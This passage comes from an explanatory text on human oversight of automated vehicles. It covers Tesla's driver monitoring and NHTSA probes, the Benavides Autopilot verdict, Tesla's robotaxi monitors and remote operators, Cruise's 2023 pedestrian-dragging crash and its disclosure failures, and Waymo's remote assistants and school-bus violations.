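Five seconds is about enough to stop from highway speed. A car at 70 mph covers 156 metres in that time. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the average in the review by Zhang and colleagues, the car travels 84 metres before braking and another 70 while stopping, for a total of 154. An attentive driver could therefore have prevented many of the 59 crashes in the top two rows and reduced the force of many others.

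Of the 135 drivers whose response investigators could identify, 82% did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The crashes are evidence of how owners fail as supervisors, but the 82% is not the miss rate *p*, because NHTSA examined only crashes and not the cases where an owner braked in time to prevent one.

The drivers in these crashes had also passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it paired weak checks with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving. NHTSA also objected to the name Autopilot, which suggests that the driver is not in control. In October 2026, Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reported that Tesla had renamed its other product from FSD to Tesla Assisted Driving, without specifying the countries.

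### How a car measures attention

For years Tesla monitored its drivers mainly with a sensor in the steering system that measures torque, or twisting force. While Autopilot steers, a hand resting on the wheel adds a slight torque, which the software treats as a sign that the driver is there. If the software detects no such torque for some time, it shows a warning, then sounds a chime, and finally slows the car and locks the driver out of Autopilot.

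The sensor measures force, which is only loosely related to attention, so the car may warn a driver who is watching the road but holding the wheel lightly, and fail to warn one who is reading a phone with a hand hanging from the rim. In 2021 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, hung a small weighted chain on the wheel of a Model Y and got it to drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat.

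A cabin camera works better because it records the driver's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and can look for a phone in the hand. Tesla began using the cabin camera for this in 2021, in cars that had one. A camera without infrared lighting has trouble in the dark, and sunglasses can hide the eyes. A camera also doesn't help with drivers who watch a hazard and do nothing, as some did in Volvo's experiment.

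The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, began rating these safeguards in March 2024. It asked whether each system monitored both gaze and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated, what happened when the driver ignored them, and whether the system would run with safety features such as emergency braking turned off. Of 14 systems, 11 scored "poor", including the pre-recall versions of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD. None scored "good", and only one, from Lexus, scored "acceptable". The ratings measure the presence of safeguards, and IIHS did not establish that better-rated systems crash less.

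Its behavioural studies suggest why the safeguards matter. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month in cars with different levels of assistance. By the end of the month, those whose Volvos steered for them were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. In another study, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while the driver had a hand on the wheel. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and after the first week the number of warnings that escalated fell by almost two-thirds. They had learned how to respond to the system, which could mean they watched the road more, but the sensor registers a nudge whether or not the driver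 is watching.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 (NHTSA recall 23V-838). According to NHTSA, Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers from Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored them. The update could not add a camera to older cars that lacked one. On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. The agency was concerned about crashes in updated cars and about a part of the remedy that owners had to opt into and could easily reverse. The query appears to be still open as of November 2026.

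### When the cameras cannot see

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility concerns the car's warnings to the driver. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. To compensate, it wrote software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the camera image and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

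Tesla could reply that the owner must watch the road with or without an alert, and can see fog as well as any camera. This reply is weaker for glare, because a person may see well enough through low sun that blinds a camera, and then has no reason to suspect that the software no longer detects the car ahead. In its letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA raised the possibility that drivers did not know conditions had impaired FSD.

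In the fatal crash, in November 2023, a Tesla running FSD struck a pedestrian. Tesla filed the required report in June 2024 and began improving the system's detection of poor visibility the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported such crashes because gaps in the company's data kept it from identifying them consistently.

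Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the removal of radar by saying the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. He argued that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* counters that radar works in the conditions where the cameras fail. Musk's worry has some basis, since two sensors can disagree and a false radar echo can make a car brake unnecessarily. But a second kind of sensor also gives the software something to check the cameras against. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but it does not show what the engineers concluded.

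The agency raised the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a stage that often precedes a recall. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, and the analysis was apparently still open in November. In March, Electrek counted two other federal inquiries into FSD, one into 58 incidents of traffic violations such as running red lights and one into Tesla's crash reporting.

### The Benavides verdict

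In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S ran through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Tesla argued that this made the crash his fault alone and that no car in 2019 would have prevented it. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on a road it was not designed for, monitored the driver poorly and exaggerated what the system could do.

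In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The company had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

The jurors' split of the blame is relevant to Elish's argument that blame falls on the nearest human. They assigned most of it to McGee, who had plainly stopped supervising, but they also held Tesla responsible for the conditions in which he stopped. No criminal court held Uber responsible in that way after the Tempe crash.

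### Tesla's case for supervised miles

Tesla argues that an owner and the software together are safer than a person driving alone, because the software doesn't get tired or drunk and watches all sides of the car at once, while the owner catches its mistakes. In November 2025 the company reported about 5 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, against about 700,000 for the average American driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by an analyst critical of the company, reports that a year later Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions.

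The comparison has several weaknesses. Owners choose when to use FSD, and many of its miles are on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. In Tesla's October 2026 report, 42% of the miles were off the highway. Teslas are also newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking whether FSD is on or off. A better test would compare the same owners in the same cars on the same roads, with FSD on and off.

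In 2024, NHTSA raised another problem with Tesla's crash rates for Autopilot. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and it mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Only 18% of police-recorded crashes set off an airbag. If two groups of cars each have 100 police-recorded crashes over the same distance, and an analyst counts all 100 in one group but only the 18 with airbag deployments in the other, the second group looks more than five times safer even though their crash rates are the same.

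Motorhead also claims that crashes with FSD have recently grown faster than the miles driven. Between January and September 2026, airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance rose 186% from a year earlier on city streets and 160% on highways. The shift toward city driving could explain part of any worsening in the overall crash rate, since 36% of FSD miles were off the highway a year before. Critics who discount Tesla's good average because of its highway miles must also account for the mix of roads when the average gets worse.

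Outsiders have trouble checking either claim because Tesla redacts its reports. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deadly crashes in federal records and noted that the redacted entries reveal little about them. Insurance data depend less on carmakers. In 2024, IIHS and its sister institute reported little evidence that partial automation from Nissan and BMW prevented crashes, although emergency braking does. Tesla's figures are compatible with a real benefit but do not establish one. Even a proven benefit would come from the owner and the software together, so it would not support removing the person.

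### The monitors in Austin

Tesla began to test that step in Austin in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes a service of about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human monitor in the front. The monitor usually sat in the passenger seat and could order the car to stop or pull over, but had no wheel or pedals. A monitor there can end a drive that is going wrong, but if the car swerves toward a cyclist, stopping may be the wrong response, and the monitor cannot steer away. Tesla later put monitors in the driver's seat for trips that included highways.

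Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors in the car. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, but Futurism cites a report that employees in other cars followed the first unmonitored robotaxis for the whole trip. It is unclear what these employees could do in an emergency. A person in the car behind can watch for strange driving, but sees the road ahead less well than someone in the front seat and would need a radio link to intervene.

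Some monitors stayed in the cars. In August 2026, one was riding in a Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, when the car drove at 5 mph into a large pothole full of water in a car park. The public version has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can steer it.

From May to September, the cars without monitors had 24 reported crashes: three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. By Motorhead's figures, they had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, or about one crash every 80,000 miles. That rate isn't directly comparable with Tesla's figure of 5 million miles, because the two count different things and robotaxi operators must report even minor scrapes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* puts the median speed before impact at 1 mph across all 43 robotaxi crashes, with and without monitors. In some of them, another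 vehicle hit a stationary Tesla.

In October 2026 Tesla reported zero injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles. But in September, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and one of its two riders reported seeking medical care. Tesla may not count an injury that a rider alleges but no doctor has confirmed. Its report also leaves out the miles driven with monitors, so readers can't use it to work out how many crashes the monitors prevented.

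NHTSA is considering a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars. The petition rests partly on videos from social media, and the agency has not decided whether to investigate. A person in the driver's seat could correct such an error by braking lightly, but if the seat is empty, someone outside the car has to notice the pattern of speeding.

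### Driving over a data link

Early in 2026 Senator Ed Markey asked robotaxi companies how their remote staff work. Tesla's answer differed from that of Waymo, whose remote staff advise the software but don't drive. According to Futurism, Tesla told him that its remote operators, in Austin and Palo Alto, California, may take direct control of a car at up to 10 mph after every other remedy has failed. Tesla says this lets it promptly move a car out of a bad position, such as one blocking a junction.

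Most details of the five known crashes under remote control come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays Electrek's reading of the federal reports.

| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not given |
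| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV, while passing between it and a concrete mixer | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A rubbish skip in an alley | About 1 mph |

In the first crash, the monitor could not get the car to move. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove it into the fence, even though the monitor was in the car. Motorhead found that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Two of the reports mentioned a remote operator only in the written account, not in the field meant for that.

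Speed matters so much in remote driving because video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time to return to the car. Tesla has not published the length of this delay. The following table uses an assumed total delay of 0.3 seconds, an operator reaction time of one second, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Distance travelled | At 10 mph | At 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| During the signal delay (0.3 s) | 1.3 m | 5.4 m |
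| During the operator's reaction (1 s) | 4.5 m | 17.9 m |
| While braking | 1.4 m | 22.8 m |
| Total | 7.2 m | 46.1 m |

The car stops in about one and a half times its own length at 10 mph, but needs six times that distance at 40 mph. If network congestion stretched the delay to a full second, the car would travel another 3 metres at the lower speed and another 12 metres at the higher one. The speed cap therefore removes most of the danger from delay and limits the force of any impact.

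At 1 mph the car moves only about 60 centimetres during the delay and the operator's reaction time combined. That is enough to hit something in a narrow alley, but a careful operator would still have room to creep and stop. Poor judgement of distance may have mattered more than the delay. An operator at a screen cannot lean out to check the gap beside a bumper or feel a wheel touch the kerb. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the delay or poor judgement of distance caused the crashes.

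The 10 mph cap also limits which failures a remote driver can correct. The driver can move a stopped car, but cannot protect a pedestrian whom a robotaxi fails to detect at 35 mph. A Tesla with no front-seat monitor therefore relies on its software alone to avoid the kind of failure that killed Brown.

Five low-speed crashes can't be judged as a safety record without the number of takeovers, which Tesla refused to give Markey on the ground that it would reveal trade secrets. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects a different motive. She told Wired that companies hide how often their remote staff step in because the number would show how far the cars are from driving themselves.

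## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023: no one in the seat

In September 2021 Cruise began running taxis in San Francisco with nobody inside to supervise them. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of one of these taxis, and fled. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

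Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two into one timeline and advises readers to assume both show Cruise in the best possible light.

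### The first impact

The taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Taxi's speed |
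|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
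| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again | Rising to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect | Moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | 0 |

The software had detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the taxi held its speed for about a second and then sped up slightly. The software lost track of her intermittently as she tumbled, and finally braked because something it could not identify was in the lane.

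Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Few systems would respond that quickly, but the taxi had reason to brake earlier, when the Nissan hit her. It was then still about 23 metres from the point where it would run into her, and firm braking would have stopped it in less than 5 metres. Exponent also wrote that the taxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation.

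Koopman also criticises the taxi's earlier behaviour. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She did clear the lane, as predicted, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise.

### Why the taxi moved off again

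Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over after many others. Pulling over makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The manoeuvre aims for a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition".

The choice depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it and how severe the collision seemed. The software determined the side from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying so low and so close to the taxi that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi, recorded a side collision and chose to pull over. If it had recorded a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop.

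The software stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but that did not affect this choice, because Cruise's collision rules treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, Cruise's had a cautious rule for objects whose class was uncertain, but it had no such rule for objects whose position was uncertain.

A second error contributed. The taxi had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, so it had no need to move. But the stored map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

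A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes activated when a wheel ran over her, and the same wheel later spun as her body resisted the car's movement. The resulting mismatch in wheel speeds eventually stopped the taxi, although the software still had not recognised that anyone was there. According to Koopman, Quinn Emanuel's report indicates that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

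The wheelspin and the bump, together with an impact and a pedestrian who had disappeared a few metres away, strongly suggested that a person was under the car. On their own, wheelspin could mean a slippery road and a bump could mean debris.

The fallback manoeuvre depended on the perception system when it was likely to perform poorly. A collision can put a person where the sensors have no clear view, and pulling over is safe only if the car can confirm that nobody is there. Koopman would require a car to locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath, before it moves. He suspects that Cruise favoured moving because the city had criticised it for stranded taxis that blocked streets. That is plausible, but the two investigations did not cover the company's safety practices, so they neither confirm nor refute it.

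### What a person would have changed

Exponent judged the two parts of the crash differently. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It estimated that a driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which is at least 3.1 seconds in all. The Cruise car hit her only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Exponent also said that some drivers would not have seen the Nissan hit her, because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

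The margin is narrower than it appears from these figures. The taxi took 2.9 seconds at nearly full speed, and a braking car would have taken longer to cover the same distance. Exponent calculated that braking had to begin 0.78 seconds before the impact, so a driver who saw the Nissan hit her and responded within 2.1 seconds could have stopped in time. That is at the fast end of Exponent's range of response times, so its conclusion probably holds for most people. A cautious driver might also have slowed on seeing a pedestrian stranded in the next lane, which would have made the crash easier to avoid.

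Exponent had no such doubts about the dragging, concluding that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and that one in the seat could have prevented the dragging. The timing supports him, because the taxi took almost two seconds to stop after the impact, long enough for many attentive drivers to have a foot on the brake before it tried to move again. Even an inattentive driver, such as the one in Tempe, would have felt the impact.

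The remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, had much less chance to help. The taxi sent them a three-second video of the collision and was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds. According to notes from later interviews, one assistant saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts. The pullover lasted seven seconds, in which an assistant would have had to understand a delayed picture and get a command back to the car. Cruise also said its assistants did not steer or control the cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

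The software did not wait for a remote assistant, so a faster one would not have solved this problem. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that waiting for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian would have avoided the dragging. The car would have blocked a lane for perhaps a minute. However, confirmation depends on the assistant's view and judgement. Cruise first graded the crash as minor because, according to Koopman, remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision". An assistant who saw only the short video might have approved the pullover. The wide-angle view on the left, which showed the pedestrian's legs, would have been far more useful.

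Cruise's remote staff also do not appear to have called the emergency services. A bystander called them, and when rescuers arrived, they used the car's link to ask the remote assistants to keep it still.

### How often Cruise's cars asked for help

A month after the crash, a news story reported that workers intervened to help Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the company's chief executive, replied that this figure counted every remote session a car started. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reports him saying that the cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it, and that they resolved many sessions themselves before anyone looked. He said the cars received assistance for 2–4% of driving time. Gizmodo reports that the company then gave a figure of one session every four to five miles.

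The two sides therefore disagreed more about what counts as an intervention than about the number. Cruise's figures are also consistent with each other. Assuming a taxi averages 10 mph in city traffic, a session every four to five miles means one every 24 to 30 minutes. If sessions take up 2–4% of the time, each would last between half a minute and a little over a minute.

Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If 20 cars each need help 4% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 19% of the time. With 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, that share falls to about 4%. A large centre can share calls among its staff, which would shorten waits unless something caused many cars to call at once.

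These figures count situations in which the software detected that it might need advice. They do not measure safety, since a car that calls often may simply be cautious. On 2 October the taxi contacted its assistants after the collision but did not seek permission before moving. A company could reduce its count of sessions by making its cars more capable or by making them less likely to ask, and no one could tell which from the count alone.

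### The recall and the suspension

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision software in 950 cars. The company said a car could pull over when it should not, after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2026, that would mean one every 2.5 to 25 weeks. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October.

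The recall dealt only with what a car does after a collision. It did not address the late braking or the failure to foresee that the Nissan would hit the woman. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and five collisions, three of which caused injuries. Cruise had called the October crash its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so the two counts may cover different sets of cars. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating.

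California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars, acted sooner, suspending Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October 2023. It left one permit in place, for testing with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere.

The DMV said it suspended Cruise mainly because the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that the taxi had then moved again to pull over. The department learned this from another agency.

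Cruise employees said they had played the full video, or tried to. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version the DMV saw, but thought Cruise had probably tried to show the full video and been hindered by a poor internet connection. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting. The employees at the meeting had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and kept silent when the connection failed. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and journalists saw a video that stopped before the taxi hit the pedestrian.

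Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. That last finding deserves some caution because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, the firm did not interview the regulators, and it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Even if Cruise did not intend to mislead them, officials were judging whether the cars were safe without knowing about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash.

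Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still investigating in January 2024.

### Testing what happens after a collision

Cruise employees called the crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. The chain of events was certainly unusual, but a tester only needed to ask what the taxi would do if a person was underneath it after an impact, without imagining the Nissan. People can end up under a car in more ordinary ways, such as by slipping off a kerb or falling from a bicycle.

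On a closed track, engineers could place a soft dummy low in front of the car, let the car touch it at low speed and check that the car then stays still. They would repeat this with the dummy beside the car, partly beneath it, or with only a leg in view of one camera. A cheaper test would use only software to replay the signals of a frontal impact, but with the object's tracked position deleted or shifted to one side. The car should stay still whenever a person it was recently tracking has disappeared nearby. A third test would put a wrong lane edge in the map to see whether a map error can make a car move after a crash.

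Lists of scenarios drawn from ordinary traffic tend to omit such cases because fleets record very few collisions with people over millions of miles. The lists also reflect developers' usual focus on whether the car avoids the pedestrian. A simulated run that ends in contact has already failed that test, so continuing it seems to have little point. Continuing would also be harder, because the simulator would have to model a body under the car, blocked sensors and a wheel that has lost its grip.

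Testers can avoid this gap by starting from the harm. They take each manoeuvre the car can perform without permission, assume that a person is in the way and that the perception system has missed her, and ask what would stop the car. In Cruise's pullover on 2 October, only a mismatch in wheel speeds would stop it. This method also produces more cases than anyone can test, so developers must still rank them by how severe they are, how likely they are and how hard they are to fix. A person trapped under a moving car would rank high, since the injuries are severe and the car can easily wait for confirmation.

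Cruise had the means to look for the fault before the crash. Afterward, it took about three weeks to search its past driving data and run extensive simulations to find out when the same error could recur.

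## Waymo's remote assistants: the Austin school buses and the San Francisco power failure

Cruise's taxi moved off without waiting for its remote assistants, whereas Waymo's cars can wait for an answer. This failed twice in the winter of 2025–26. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco caused so many Waymo cars to request help that the assistants fell behind, and cars stood in the road. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about it. The assistant answered wrongly, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

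### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistants to seven companies. All seven replied that their vehicles can drive safely without the assistants. For example, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that one of Aurora's driverless trucks should be no less safe if its request for assistance goes unanswered, because it would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

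Waymo's reply to Markey describes the exchange in more detail.

1. The software meets a situation it finds ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed by itself, so a request does not always mean that the car is stuck.
2. The car keeps driving, slows or stops, depending on the situation. The software stays in control throughout.
3. The request goes to a shared pool, which assigns it to a free assistant certified for that kind of question. The assistant sees the scene through the car's cameras.
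4. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path, then returns to the pool.
5. The software compares the advice with what the sensors currently show, and uses or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Remote assistants answer within seconds on average. The signal takes about 0.15 seconds each way to Waymo's American centres and 0.25 seconds to those abroad, so the person spends most of the time reading and deciding. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

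Assistants do not watch the cars between requests. This spares them the long, uneventful watching that wore down Mackworth's volunteers, but it also means they have not seen what happened just before each request. Waymo says the requests are not meant to help the car avoid collisions, which it must do alone.

Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving is a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

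### What the companies would not disclose

Waymo told Markey that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. A team based in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. Assistants must have a clean driving record and retrain every six months, and they may not bring personal devices into the work area.

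None of the seven companies would disclose how often its assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that such rates change quickly and that companies count them differently. Waymo said the raw number was irrelevant to how well its cars drive, because the software withdraws so many requests for help. It also claimed confidentiality for its answer to a question about crashes and near misses in which an assistant had played a part.

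Waymo's other figures set a loose upper limit on the rate. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drive about 4 million miles a week, which leaves 10.6 seconds of an assistant's time per mile. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the assistants cannot give more than about one every three miles. The true rate could easily be a hundredth of that. Missy Cummings suspects that companies hide this number to conceal how much their cars need people. Her suspicion is reasonable, because the rate affects how long a fleet could run without assistants. If they became unavailable, a fleet that needs a person every three miles would stop working within minutes, while one that needs a person every 300 miles could run almost normally for hours.

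The companies' objections are partly reasonable, as the dispute over Cruise's figures showed. But Waymo could publish the number of answers that changed what a car did, which would exclude requests the software withdrew. Markey had asked for that proportion.

Markey's report also criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven to employ assistants abroad, who hold local driving licences instead of American ones. Knowledge of local road rules matters, and Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in them. The report's complaint about signal delay is weaker, because an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference to an exchange that takes several seconds. An assistant in Michigan made the best-documented error, so neither concern explains it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate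 the industry's practices.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Drivers must wait even if the road looks empty, because the bus can hide a child who is about to cross.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had one media report, but because Waymo's cars were then driving about 2 million miles a week, it judged that similar incidents had very probably happened before.

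Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars not to hold up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could treat a car correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the path.

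In these cases the perception system worked correctly, since the car recognised the bus and slowed or stopped. The fault was in how the planner weighed two rules against each other after a change to a different part of the software. A test of the new prediction method alone could have shown an improvement. To find the fault, engineers had to simulate a school-bus stop with the complete software and keep the simulation running after the car had halted.

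Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Waymo points out in the filing that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people. That reduces the danger, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child can step out from in front of a bus too late for anyone to see them and brake.

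The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes one in which a car passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district said that five of the violations came in November, after Waymo reported updating the software. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, which took until November 17 to reach the whole fleet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could show that the problem was solved. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo refused.

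### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

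The Waymo sent its assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them apparently driven by people, and there was no crash.

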